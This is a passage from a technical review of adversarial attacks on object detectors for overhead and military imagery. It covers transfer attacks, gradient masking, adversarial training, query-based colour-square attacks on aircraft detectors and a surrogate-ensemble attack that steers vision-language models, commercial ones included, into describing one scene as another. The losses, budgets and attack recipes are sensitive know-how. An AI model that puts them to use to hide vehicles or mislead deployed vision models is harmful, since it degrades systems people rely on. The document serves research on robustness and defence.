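The guarantee fails if the white-box attack didn't find the worst case. It also doesn't cover transferred perturbations with a larger budget, and the transfer attacks on overhead images often used 20/255 or no fixed limit, while 8/255 is common in adversarial training. The inequality applies to the loss, but experimenters report mAP. One perturbation can raise the loss less than another and still lower mAP more, for example by pushing many detections just below the threshold.

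Resistance to transferred attacks is even weaker evidence of resistance to white-box attacks. Winter and colleagues took perturbations that an older attack, TOG, had generated using its own implementation of YOLOv3. The perturbations lowered that implementation's mAP from 78.7% to 1.9%, but lowered a different implementation's mAP only from 75.8% to 59.5%, though neither had any defence. An experimenter who retrains a detector and tests it on old attack images may therefore see a large recovery in mAP just because the weights have changed.

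DINO, a later relative of DETR, had a large Swin backbone and no adversarial training, yet it lost only 15% of its mAP to perturbations built on Faster R-CNN and 27% to those built on YOLOv3. The same attack, the feature attack of Ding and colleagues, reduced the original DETR's mAP by about 90%. But Li, Chen and Hu reduced the score of an ordinary DN-DETR, another relative of DETR, from 61.9% to 0.2% with a white-box attack limited to 4/255. The DINO and DN-DETR results aren't directly comparable, because DN-DETR is a different model and had a ResNet-50 backbone. Still, the DN-DETR result makes it unsafe to infer from DINO's transfer results that an attacker with its weights would fail.

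DINO was also less resistant when the surrogate's backbone was more like its own. Perturbations built on a Mask R-CNN with a small Swin backbone removed 40% of DINO's mAP.

### Masked gradients

If a transferred perturbation does more damage than the white-box attack, the white-box attack was too weak. A common cause is gradient masking, where the network's gradient near the clean image no longer points towards perturbations that cause errors, even though such perturbations still exist.

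Suppose a detector's loss is 1.0 on a clean image, rises to 1.1 if a group of pixels darkens by 8 levels, and rises to 3.0 if the same group brightens by 8. Training has distorted the loss in a small region around the clean image, so the gradient there points towards darkening. A one-step white-box attack follows that gradient and raises the loss only to 1.1. A surrogate detector without this distortion has a gradient that points towards brightening, so a perturbation computed on the surrogate raises the original detector's loss to 3.0. A defender who ran only the white-box test would report that the detector is robust.

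Adversarial training with one-step attacks can itself produce small irregularities in a model's loss surface. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found this in image classifiers in 2017. Their networks had learned to weaken the one-step attack rather than to resist strong perturbations, and perturbations from undefended models still fooled them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) then examined nine recently published defences for classifiers and found that seven relied on similar effects.

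*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) presents RobustDet, a version of SSD with an extra network that classifies images as clean or attacked and adapts the feature extraction to match. The paper reports 41.5% mAP under a white-box class attack, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Li, Chen and Hu attacked the released model with the same perturbation budget of 8/255 but cut the step size from 8/255 to 2/255. Its mAP fell to 0.7%, compared with 1.3% for an undefended SSD.

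Step size matters because the attack clips each pixel's total change to a limit. If the limit is 8 levels, an attack that starts at the clean image and moves 8 levels at a time can only leave each pixel at −8, 0 or +8. Steps of 2 levels allow nine positions, so the attack can follow the loss much more closely. According to Li, Chen and Hu, RobustDet's extra network reacts only to large changes, so a series of small ones evades it. Strictly speaking, this was not gradient masking, since the gradients worked well with smaller steps, but the larger steps similarly made the detector seem more robust than it was.

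A transfer test could have shown that the published attack was inadequate without any such analysis. It would have done so if any perturbation from another detector stayed within 8/255 and took RobustDet below 41.5%. Finding no such perturbation would not have shown that the attack was adequate, because a white-box attack can beat every transferred one and still be far from the worst case.

### The surrogate–victim grid

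To test whether adversarial training blocks transfer, an experimenter needs a standard and an adversarially trained version of each detector, and must use each version once as surrogate and once as victim. The table shows which of these combinations two studies of everyday photographs tested, and how much of the victim's score on clean images each attack removed, as a share of that score.

| Surrogate | Standard victim | Adversarially trained victim |
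|---|---|---|
| Standard | Faster R-CNN 91%, YOLOv3 70% | Faster R-CNN 13–86%, YOLOv3 5–39%, depending on the training attack |
| Adversarially trained | Not measured in either study | DN-DETR 27–31% |

The top row comes from Winter and colleagues and the bottom row from Li, Chen and Hu. The attacks, detectors and budgets differ, so the rows aren't comparable. In particular, the grid doesn't show whether attacks built on a standard or a robust surrogate work better against a defended detector.

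Adversarial training usually lowers a detector's clean score, so the effect of an attack is best measured against the victim's own clean score. A defended detector that falls from 60% to 48% under attack has lost 20% of its clean score. Comparing it with an undefended version at 80% would wrongly give a loss of 40%.

Each victim also needs a white-box result, to check for masked gradients, and a control that received the same amount of extra training on clean images. Winter and colleagues tested a COCO-trained YOLOv3 on VOC under a mild version of EBAD, a mislabelling attack. Extra training on clean VOC images alone raised its mAP from 22.0% to 48.7%. Without the control, they would have credited adversarial training with an improvement that came from familiarity with VOC images.

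### Standard surrogates against trained detectors

Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on several kinds of attacked images. One set came from Ding and colleagues' feature attack, built on the detector being defended. CAA instead attacks Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together, and chooses plausible false labels based on which objects normally appear side by side. EBAD also combines surrogates, but adjusts each one's weight according to the loss of a detector it queries. Phantom Sponges is a universal perturbation built on YOLOv3 that fills images with false objects.

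The table shows how the resulting detectors fared against the feature attack when another detector served as surrogate. All values are mAP in percent.

| Images used for extra training | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, attack from YOLOv3 | YOLOv3, clean | YOLOv3, attack from Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 7.4 | 75.8 | 22.4 |
| Clean images | 80.4 | 6.9 | 75.8 | 23.3 |
| Feature attack | 74.5 | 65.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |
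| CAA | 76.9 | 38.2 | 72.2 | 61.6 |
| EBAD, strongest version | 74.9 | 33.3 | 68.7 | 57.7 |
| Phantom Sponges | 78.1 | 10.9 | 74.1 | 45.2 |

Extra training on clean images made almost no difference against this attack, so the improvements in the other rows came from training on attacked images. Training on the feature attack helped most. After training only on perturbations built on Faster R-CNN, Faster R-CNN resisted those built on YOLOv3 almost as well (65.1%, compared with 67.4% for those built on Faster R-CNN).

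How well adversarial training worked depended more on the attack method than on the surrogate. Faster R-CNN trained on CAA perturbations aimed at both detectors still fell to about 38% mAP under the feature attack, whichever of the two was the surrogate. Protection was better in the reverse case. Faster R-CNN trained on the feature attack kept 65.5% mAP under the strong version of CAA, compared with 3.4% for the undefended detector.

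These scores are not white-box results, even where the surrogate and victim share a name. Winter and colleagues reused the attacks from their earlier comparison of undefended detectors, so the perturbations were apparently computed against the undefended weights. An attacker who obtained the defended weights, or built a similarly defended surrogate, could compute new perturbations. The 13% loss for Faster R-CNN therefore measures protection against an attacker who doesn't adapt.

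Protection also depended heavily on the amount of attacked training data. Under the feature attack built on its undefended version, YOLOv3's mAP was 53.0% when all the training images came from CAA, but 23.0% when only a quarter did. Using the smaller share recovered about two points of clean mAP. Mixing in a few attacked images may therefore do little harm to accuracy on clean scenes but also add little protection.

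### Adversarially trained surrogates

An attacker who suspects that the operator has used adversarial training can adversarially train the surrogate too. Li, Chen and Hu tested this with Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR, each in two versions, one with a ResNet-50 backbone and one with ConvNeXt, a more recent CNN. All six had robust backbones and further adversarial training on COCO, and the attack budget was 4/255.

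A white-box attack lowered the mAP of DN-DETR with ResNet-50 from 49.1% on clean images to 27.7%. Perturbations built on the other two ResNet-50 detectors lowered it to about 34%, and those built on the three ConvNeXt detectors lowered it to between 35.3% and 35.9%. The drops from transferred attacks were thus 62 to 71% as large as the drop from the white-box attack. Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt shows a similar pattern. Its mAP was 55.4% on clean images, 32.4% under its own white-box attack, 36.3% under the attack built on FCOS with the same backbone, and 41.0 to 42.6% under attacks built on the ResNet-50 detectors.

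Adversarial training reduced the absolute damage from the perturbations, but the detectors still shared weaknesses. The theory of fragile features may explain this, since training on attacked images discourages a network from relying on such features. Much of a perturbation built on a standard surrogate then targets features the victim no longer uses, while one built on an adversarially trained surrogate is more likely to target the features that remain. Testing this would require using both kinds of surrogate against the same defended victim, with the same attack and perturbation budget.

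As with undefended detectors, a shared backbone helped the attacker more than a shared type of head, but the difference here was modest. For DN-DETR, changing the surrogate's backbone as well as its head raised its mAP under attack by less than two points.

Much less is known about whether an adversarially trained detector makes a good surrogate for attacking an undefended one. For classifiers, *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* finds that slightly robust surrogates work best and attributes this to a trade-off between smoothness and similarity. The advantage shrinks with stronger adversarial training. An attacker who doesn't know whether the victim has a defence might do best using both a standard and a robust surrogate.

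Under the white-box class attack, the defended Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 lost 45% of its AP on large COCO objects but 63% on small ones. COCO counts objects as small if they cover less than 32 by 32 pixels, as many vehicles and ships in overhead images do. The larger proportional loss suggests that small objects benefit less from the defence, although Li, Chen and Hu stress that accuracy under attack follows clean accuracy across object sizes, which is true of the ranking.

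### Training on attacks from several models

To address the masked gradients in their classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues used ensemble adversarial training, which adds perturbations built on other, fixed models to the training images. The network being trained cannot weaken these perturbations by masking its own gradient, because that gradient isn't used to compute them. The resulting ImageNet classifiers resisted attacks built on models they had not trained against, and one of them won the first round of a 2017 competition for defences. More elaborate transfer attacks later lowered the accuracy of these classifiers considerably.

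CAA training is the closest equivalent to the 2017 method in the experiments on detectors, since its perturbations target Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 at once. Unlike that method, it always uses an undefended version of the detector in training as one of its two surrogates. The adversarial test images are also built only on those two surrogates, so the experiment can't show how a detector trained on attacks from several models performs against attacks built on a new surrogate.

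Phantom Sponges is a cleaner test of transfer when the defended detector is Faster R-CNN, because the perturbation is built entirely on YOLOv3. Training Faster R-CNN on this perturbation raised its mAP under Phantom Sponges from 65.7% to 75.0%, but only from 7.4% to 10.9% under the feature attack from the same surrogate. The detector mostly learned to ignore the one fixed pattern it was trained on.

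Training on more than one attack method seems to help more. Winter and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on a mixture of three-quarters feature attack and one-quarter EBAD. Its mAP under the strongest EBAD attack was 62.1%, compared with 51.5% after training on the feature attack alone. Its mAP under the feature attack from YOLOv3 hardly changed (63.7% against 65.1%). EBAD changes labels, while the feature attack disturbs both labels and locations.

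A defender who also wants several surrogates should probably vary their backbones before their heads, given how attacks transferred between the six defended detectors. The 2026 benchmark tested perturbations built on a transformer backbone only against undefended detectors. The obvious next test is to use them against a Faster R-CNN that has trained only on attacks from CNNs.

### Three defences for overhead images

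Researchers have adapted these ideas to overhead detectors in at least three ways, but the results fill little of the grid.

The most recent method, from *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness* (Ci, Liu and colleagues, 2025), builds perturbations against the class, box and confidence losses together and balances the loss over classes. On VOC and DIOR, it improved resistance to white-box and black-box attacks and kept accuracy high on clean images. The abstract doesn't include mAP for white-box attacks, black-box attacks or clean images, or the surrogate used for the black-box attacks.

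If the surrogate, the model used to craft the perturbations, isn't specified, "black-box" could mean several things. An undefended copy of the same detector tests whether the new weights resist old perturbations, as happened with the two copies of YOLOv3 without any defence. A detector with another backbone tests transfer between designs, and an adversarially trained one tests an attacker who adapts. Better robustness to attacks built on the undefended copy is not evidence of better robustness to attacks built on the adversarially trained detector.

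In *Structured Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Images*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2024) move adversarial training to an earlier stage. They train a transformer backbone to fill in hidden parts of unlabelled images while an attack perturbs the input, then use the backbone in a detector. They report better clean accuracy and robustness on three datasets, whether or not the detector is adversarially trained afterwards. The abstract again gives no scores and does not mention transfer attacks.

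This approach is promising because robust backbones have a large effect on VOC and COCO. Its effect on transfer would be hard to interpret without a control, though, because a backbone pretrained without labels might resist perturbations from a conventional surrogate even if its pre-training included no attacks. Comparing it with a backbone that learned to fill in clean images would separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of pre-training without labels.

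More detailed scores exist for a 2023 extension of RobustDet that adds consistency regularisation. A decoder reconstructs a clean image from an attacked image's features, and an extra loss penalises differences between the detector's predictions for the reconstruction and the original. Like RobustDet, the detector is an SSD whose filters adapt to each image.

On the ship dataset HRSC2016, the detector's mAP was about 83% on clean images and between 15% and 19% under four gradient-based attacks. Its mAP under attack was 5 to 6 points higher than RobustDet's, but still roughly four-fifths below its own clean score. The improvement under attack was at most 4.3 points on UCAS-AOD and between 1.3 and 1.6 points on DIOR. No test used a separate surrogate, so there is no black-box mAP for the method.

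Even the white-box scores may be too high. The experiments followed the settings of earlier robust detectors, including RobustDet, with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. If they also kept the step size of 8 levels, smaller steps could lower the scores further, as they did for RobustDet on VOC. But the newer detector's extra reconstruction loss might protect it where RobustDet failed. Attacking it with smaller steps, and with perturbations from an ordinary SSD, would show whether it does.

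### From small pixel changes to patches

Training with a budget of 8/255 prepares a detector for perturbations that change each pixel by at most 8 levels. Adversarial patches exceed this limit by design. Suppose a patch covers 1% of an image and changes each pixel beneath it by 80 levels. The square root of the summed squared changes is the same as if every pixel in the image had changed by 8 levels. But the patch concentrates the change on a few objects, where each pixel changes by ten times the training limit.

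The min-max objective doesn't guarantee that a detector trained against whole-image attacks will resist patches. Some protection might carry over, because a network that relies less on fragile features may also be harder to mislead with a strong pattern. But carry-over was limited even between different whole-image attacks. Training on the strongest version of EBAD left Faster R-CNN with 33% mAP under the feature attack. Neither Winter and colleagues nor Li, Chen and Hu tested their defended detectors against patches, so their results don't show how much protection would remain.

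The patch defences that Winter and colleagues review include Meta Adversarial Training, from 2021, which uses universal patches in training. Another method limits how much a detector can use an object's surroundings, since a patch outside the object's box works by exploiting them. This would be relevant to patterns on the ground beside an aircraft, but it could also reduce accuracy on small vehicles, where the road or car park may be one of the few cues the detector has.

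## What can an adversary achieve without access to the model?

An adversary who lacks the target detector's weights can still seriously degrade its performance if they can query it, or if their surrogate model shares training data or pretrained weights with it. Attacks without any of these advantages usually have a much smaller measured effect on detectors, and the adversary cannot check whether the attack worked.

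The word "black-box" covers all of these situations, so it helps to grade adversaries by what they know.

| The adversary has | How the adversary might get it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The detector family | A publication, tender or product description | Building the surrogate on a related design |
| The training data | The operator used a public dataset such as DOTA | Training the surrogate on the same images |
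| The pretrained backbone | Developers tend to start from a few published networks | Attacking the published weights directly |
| Answers to queries | A commercial product, an online service or an insider | Adjusting the attack until it works |
| None of these | – | Guessing, and hoping that the surrogate is similar enough |

Few experiments isolate a single factor. In the aircraft transfer matrix, for example, patches transferred somewhat better within the YOLO family, but every surrogate also shared its victim's training dataset.

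### Overlap in training data

In *An Empirical Study on Cross-Data Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors*, Staff, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained Darknet networks, the type used in YOLOv3, on datasets that shared images to varying degrees, and attacked them with TOG. The attacks transferred better when the surrogate's and victim's training data overlapped more.

A larger experiment on ships gave less clear-cut results. *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models* (Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues, 2025) covers a large and a small version each of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, all trained on three ship datasets separately and in every combination, for a total of 42 detectors. Each detector served as the surrogate for attacks on all 42, including itself, which made 1,764 attacks. The perturbations had a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, and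 were meant to make the victim report ships that weren't there. The cameras were at surface level, so the ships look quite different from ships in satellite images.

The table shows the average share of mAP that the attacks removed, calculated from the published averages for surrogates trained on a single dataset.

| Surrogate trained on | Victims that had also trained on it | Victims that had not |
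|---|---|---|
| ABOships-PLUS | 22% | 2% |
| SMD-Plus | 10% | 7% |
| SeaShips | 5% | 6% |

Six of the 144 attacks in each row of the middle column are white-box. Even if those six had removed all of the victims' mAP, the other attacks in the ABOships row would still average at least 18%. In the SMD-Plus row, the white-box attacks could account for the whole difference.

The ABOships row probably exaggerates the effect of overlap for another reason. Detectors trained and tested on ABOships lost the most mAP under attack, which Manasut and colleagues attribute to small ships that blend into the background. All the victims in that row's middle column had trained on these difficult images, and none in the last column had. The imbalance is reversed in the other two rows, where half of the victims that shared data had trained on ABOships, compared with two-thirds of those that didn't. The true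 effect of overlap therefore probably lies between the rows. Comparing different surrogates against the same victim would remove the problem.

Surrogates trained on all three datasets removed 11.2% of mAP on average, slightly more than the 9.4% for those trained on one. But a surrogate trained on all three always shares data with its victim. Among attacks without shared data, Manasut and colleagues found no significant difference between surrogates trained on one dataset and on two. An adversary who can't find out which data the operator used should therefore collect as many public datasets as possible, mainly to raise the chance of including the one the operator used.

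Manasut and colleagues also report that the choice of YOLO version made no difference when the surrogate and victim shared no data. That finding is doubtful because the paper reverses the attack counts for this comparison. The design gives 432 attacks without shared data and 1,332 with it.

All these rates are low, partly because the attack used neither momentum nor varied inputs. It also added false ships, and a false box lowers average precision only if the detector ranks it above some of the correct ones. Many false ships could therefore badly confuse an operator while barely changing mAP. The patches that Lu and colleagues tested on aircraft kept at least half their effect when the surrogate and victim had trained on different datasets, so how much an attacker loses by not knowing the training data seems to depend on how similar the datasets are.

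An adversary can optimise a patch without using the victim's training images if the surrogate was trained on them. Bayer and colleagues optimised their patches on photographs from the INRIA dataset, and the patches still worked on photographs from COCO. However, all 28 of their detectors had been trained on COCO, so the result applies to an adversary who knows the training data and lacks only the test images.

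### A published backbone

*On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) examines what an adversary can do with only a downloaded backbone, without overhead images or knowledge of the victim's task.

Their attack picks a few neurons in the published network and drives them to abnormal values. A neuron here is one of the numbers that the backbone passes to its final layers. With $\phi_j$ as the value of neuron $j$ and $K$ as the number of neurons, the perturbation $\delta$ minimises

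$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(t_j - \phi_j(x+\delta)\right)^2, \qquad t_j = \mu_j + 10\,\sigma_j$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on ordinary photographs. One neuron in ResNet50 had a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.2, so its target was 2.2. Whatever the final layers do with that neuron, they have never had to deal with such a value. The strongest version attacks twelve neurons, chosen because their values are closely related.

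Bai and colleagues optimised each perturbation on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255, then added the same pattern to every test image. They attacked scene classifiers for two overhead datasets, UCM and AID. Accuracy fell by an average of 76 percentage points on UCM and 80 on AID when the adversary knew the backbone, and by 48 and 60 points when the adversary had built the perturbation on a different network.

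Results varied widely around the averages. A ResNet50 classifier for UCM got 94% of clean images right. Its accuracy fell to 14% under perturbations built on the published ResNet50, to 39% under those built on the smaller ResNet18, and to between 61% and 64% under those built on two VGG networks. Perturbations were therefore most effective when built on the same backbone, but those built on a related one still did much more damage than those built on the VGG networks.

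These figures probably overstate the danger to detectors. Bai and colleagues retrained only the last one to three layers, so the victim models computed the same features as the downloaded model. Developers of detectors usually continue training the backbone too, which changes its features, although the transfer between detectors with the same type of backbone suggests that much of the weakness remains. An operator who keeps a large published backbone frozen to save computing time comes closest to the case tested here. The results tables also lack a comparison with random noise of the same size, and 16/255 is a large perturbation budget.

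### Attacks that need only the output

In principle, an adversary can query the victim to estimate its gradient instead of using a surrogate's. Changing one pixel value and recording the change in the loss gives one component of the gradient. But an 800-by-800 colour image has 1.92 million pixel values, so a single gradient would take that many queries, and an iterated attack needs a new gradient at every step. Practical query attacks therefore search over far fewer variables.

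*ColorFD* does this by placing four small squares of plain colour on each aircraft. If a square needs two numbers for its position and three for its colour, four squares need only 20. The method, called differential evolution, keeps a population of candidate solutions, each of which describes all the squares in the image. To challenge candidate $x_i$, it combines others:

$$v = x_{r_1} + F\,(x_{\text{best}} - x_i) + F\,(x_{r_2} - x_{r_3})$$

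Here $x_{\text{best}}$ is the best candidate so far, the three $x_r$ are other members of the population, and $F$ sets the size of the change. The attack mixes $v$ with $x_i$, pastes the resulting squares into the image and queries the detector. It then takes the highest confidence among the correct boxes for each aircraft and adds these values up, with a lower total meaning a better candidate.

Using only the total confidence wastes information when an image contains several aircraft. Suppose the detector's confidences for two aircraft are 0.8 and 0.3 with the current squares, and 0.4 and 0.9 with new ones. The total rises from 1.1 to 1.3, so the ordinary method would reject the new squares. *ColorFD* also tries the new squares on the first aircraft with the old ones on the second. If the squares on each aircraft don't affect the confidence for the other, the total falls to 0.7.

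The table gives the share of the 407 test aircraft that each detector missed.

| Attack | What the adversary used | YOLOv3u | YOLOv5u | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Nothing | 7% | 3% | 11% |
| Bbox-Att, an earlier query attack | Outputs | 43% | 43% | 50% |
| *ColorFD*, searching the whole aircraft | Outputs | 71% | 71% | 95% |
| *ColorFD*, searching sensitive regions | Outputs | 79% | 80% | 88% |
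| AP-PA patch | Weights | 70% | 59% | 89% |
| BADEI patch | Weights | 77% | 78% | 95% |

Using only the model's outputs, *ColorFD* matched two attacks that used the model's weights. But the comparison gives *ColorFD* an advantage, because it fits its squares to each aircraft in each image, whereas AP-PA uses one pattern for all aircraft.

The attack is hard to carry out because it needs many queries. The search runs for up to 100 rounds with a population multiplier of 3. If that means three candidates per variable, as it does in common software for this method, one aircraft takes about 6,000 queries and an image with four aircraft about 24,000. Locating the sensitive regions takes more queries. On all three detectors, these regions lay mostly around the wings and the front and middle of the fuselage, so the attack can reuse a map of them for similar aircraft. Using the map raised the success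 rate on Faster R-CNN to 99%, but the test used the same 306 aircraft as the map.

A military operator has little reason to let outsiders submit images and see the detector's boxes and confidence scores. Thousands of nearly identical images would also be easy to notice. Hiding the scores makes an attack harder, because most small changes to an image then leave the visible output the same, and the adversary cannot tell which of them help. An adversary is more likely to get query access through a civilian version of the same product, an insider, or a captured drone that runs its detector on board. A captured drone may also contain the model's weights, in which case the adversary no longer needs queries.

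An adversary may sometimes learn something about a pattern from how a drone responds to it. If a drone that attacks vehicles passes over one with a pattern on its roof, the pattern may have worked, or the drone may have had another target. Each attempt gives one ambiguous answer, while *ColorFD* needs thousands of answers.

Finally, the search fits the squares to a particular picture. In a physical test, the researchers stuck paper squares on four metal model aircraft under a fixed camera, and YOLOv5u missed all four. The test doesn't cover the changes in angle and light from one satellite pass to the next.

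### Attacking a system the adversary cannot inspect

The strongest results against unknown systems come from attacks on vision-language models rather than object detectors. These models answer questions about images in words, and some specialise in overhead imagery. In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to make such models describe one scene as another, for example a residential area as a car park.

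They used five versions of CLIP as surrogates. CLIP is a published network that learned to match images with captions, and it turns an image into one summary vector plus a vector for each small piece of the image. The attack minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(1 - \cos(\tilde{z}_s, z^{t}_s)\right) + 0.5\,L_{\text{local}}$$

where $\tilde{z}_s$ and $z^{t}_s$ are the summary vectors that surrogate $s$ gives the attacked image and the target image. The local term does the same for half of the pieces, chosen for how much they help to move the image towards the target. The attack runs for 300 steps with a budget of 16/255 and shuffles blocks of the image at random along the way.

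An attack counted as successful if another language model scored the victim's descriptions of the attacked image and the target as similar enough. The two columns show which datasets the attacked image and the target came from.

| Victim | UCM image, SIRI-WHU target | SIRI-WHU image, UCM target |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88% | 88% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 73% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 71% |
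| GeoChat (overhead images) | 72% | 75% |
| TeoChat (overhead images) | 71% | 73% |

Without an attack, the success rate was zero in every case. Random noise is also unlikely to explain the successes, because the victim models had to describe a specific different scene, which is much harder to cause than an ordinary mistake.

GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from 2025, is the most informative victim because its maker publishes neither its weights nor its architecture. It was also the hardest to steer in both directions. Open vision-language models often contain a CLIP encoder, so the adversary may have been attacking a model close to the backbones of some of the other victims.

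Success depended heavily on the choice of attack. With the same five surrogates and the same budget, nine attacks had success rates ranging from 2% to 50% on GPT-5-mini in the first direction. An adversary can't measure these rates on a hidden model, but could have identified the best attack by testing on the open models, since the new attack had the highest success rate on every victim. Such testing is probably the best substitute for access.

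This may carry over less well to overhead detectors, which don't share a common ancestor to the degree that vision-language models share CLIP. The attack also changes the image file, as do those of Bai and colleagues and Manasut and colleagues, so the adversary needs access to images somewhere between the camera and the model. A supplier or forwarder of images, for instance, would have that access but might well have no access to the model itself.

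### What secrecy is worth

One reading of these results is that keeping a model's weights secret gives little protection. Faint perturbations built on a publicly available model severely degraded classifiers for a task the adversary knew nothing about. Fu and colleagues steered the output of a closed commercial model. In the tabletop experiment, one printed pattern hid most model aircraft from detectors that were not used to make it.

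The opposing reading is that an adversary without access to the model can't rely on transfer, because the results vary widely. In nearly all of the best cases, the surrogate and victim shared DOTA training data, ImageNet weights, or a CLIP encoder. In the ship experiment, surrogates from the victim's family that were trained on different data reduced mAP by only 2 to 7%. An adversary who doesn't know the victim can't tell which of these cases applies.

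That uncertainty matters more to some adversaries than to others. Suppose a pattern hides 90% of aircraft from half of the detectors in use and 10% from the other half, for an average of 50%. That average may be enough for an adversary who wants to spoil an opponent's aircraft counts across many airfields. But an adversary who has to hide one particular bomber faces an even chance that the pattern is nearly useless, and a bright pattern that fails makes the bomber easier for a person to spot.

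The evidence suggests that, for overhead detectors, the second reading better describes what a blind adversary can count on. That doesn't mean an operator can rely on secrecy, because an adversary may have guessed the dataset or the backbone, and both are easy to guess if they are popular. Manasut and colleagues assumed in their scenario that the defender would retrain a well-known architecture on public data. Private training images probably give more protection than private weights.

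### Retraining, more detectors and human analysts

Retraining helps if it changes what the network has learned. Retraining only the last layers does almost nothing, since the classifiers that lost 76 to 80 points of accuracy had all been retrained this way. Training on new images, particularly from the operator's own sensors, reduces the overlap with any surrogate. The operator can also photograph a pattern already lying on an airfield, which the adversary can no longer alter, and add it to the training set.

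Running several detectors and accepting an alarm from any of them sounds like a strong defence, but its strength depends on whether they fail together. Suppose a pattern hides an aircraft from each of three detectors with a probability of 60%. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

$$0.6^3 \approx 0.22$$

Now suppose that the detectors share a weakness. In half of all scenes the pattern triggers it, and each detector misses the aircraft with a probability of 95%. In the other half, each misses it with a probability of 25%. Each detector still fails 60% of the time, but the chance that all three fail is

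$$0.5 \times 0.95^3 + 0.5 \times 0.25^3 \approx 0.44$$

The gap is much wider with ten detectors, at 0.6% if the failures are independent and 30% if they aren't. An operator who measured each detector separately would get 60% in both cases and couldn't tell which case applied.

Running several detectors doesn't help if the same pattern defeats all of them. The tabletop pattern completely blinded seven detectors, all trained on DOTA, so an operator running those seven would have gained nothing from the extra six. Different backbones and different training data should therefore help more than another detector head on the same ResNet. A different sensor may help even more, and Manasut and colleagues recommend checking cameras against radar for this reason. However, an operator who accepts an alarm from any detector will also get the false alarms from all of them.

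A human analyst will still recognise an aircraft with a brightly coloured patch on its wing, and will question the patch. But operators use detectors because they have too many images to look at. If analysts only review what the detector flags, a successful patch will prevent them from seeing the image.

Random checks are a remedy that takes little work. Suppose analysts look at 5% of the images in which the detector found nothing. They then have a 5% chance of spotting a hidden aircraft on any one pass, but if it stays put for 20 passes, the chance of spotting it at least once rises to $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Faint perturbations in the image file are harder to see than patches, but they leave the scene recognisable, so an analyst who opens the image would see houses even if the software had identified a car park.

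### Use in the field

Literature searches found no documented case of a military force using an adversarial pattern against an object detector. Neither side would have much reason to publicise one, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that such use hasn't happened.

Armed forces do use camouflage and decoys, but these differ from adversarial patterns in how they are made. Camouflage makes an object blend into its surroundings or breaks up its outline, and a decoy is a false object. Both can fool a detector as well as a person. Car tyres laid across a bomber's wings, for example, might lower a detector's confidence simply because few aircraft in the training images had tyres on them. An adversarial pattern is computed from a model's gradients or outputs, and it need not hide anything from the human eye.

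A photograph of a strangely painted vehicle is weak evidence that the paint was designed to fool detectors. Stronger evidence would be records of how the makers designed the pattern, or tests showing that a recovered pattern hides vehicles from several detectors much better than random patterns of the same size and colours do.
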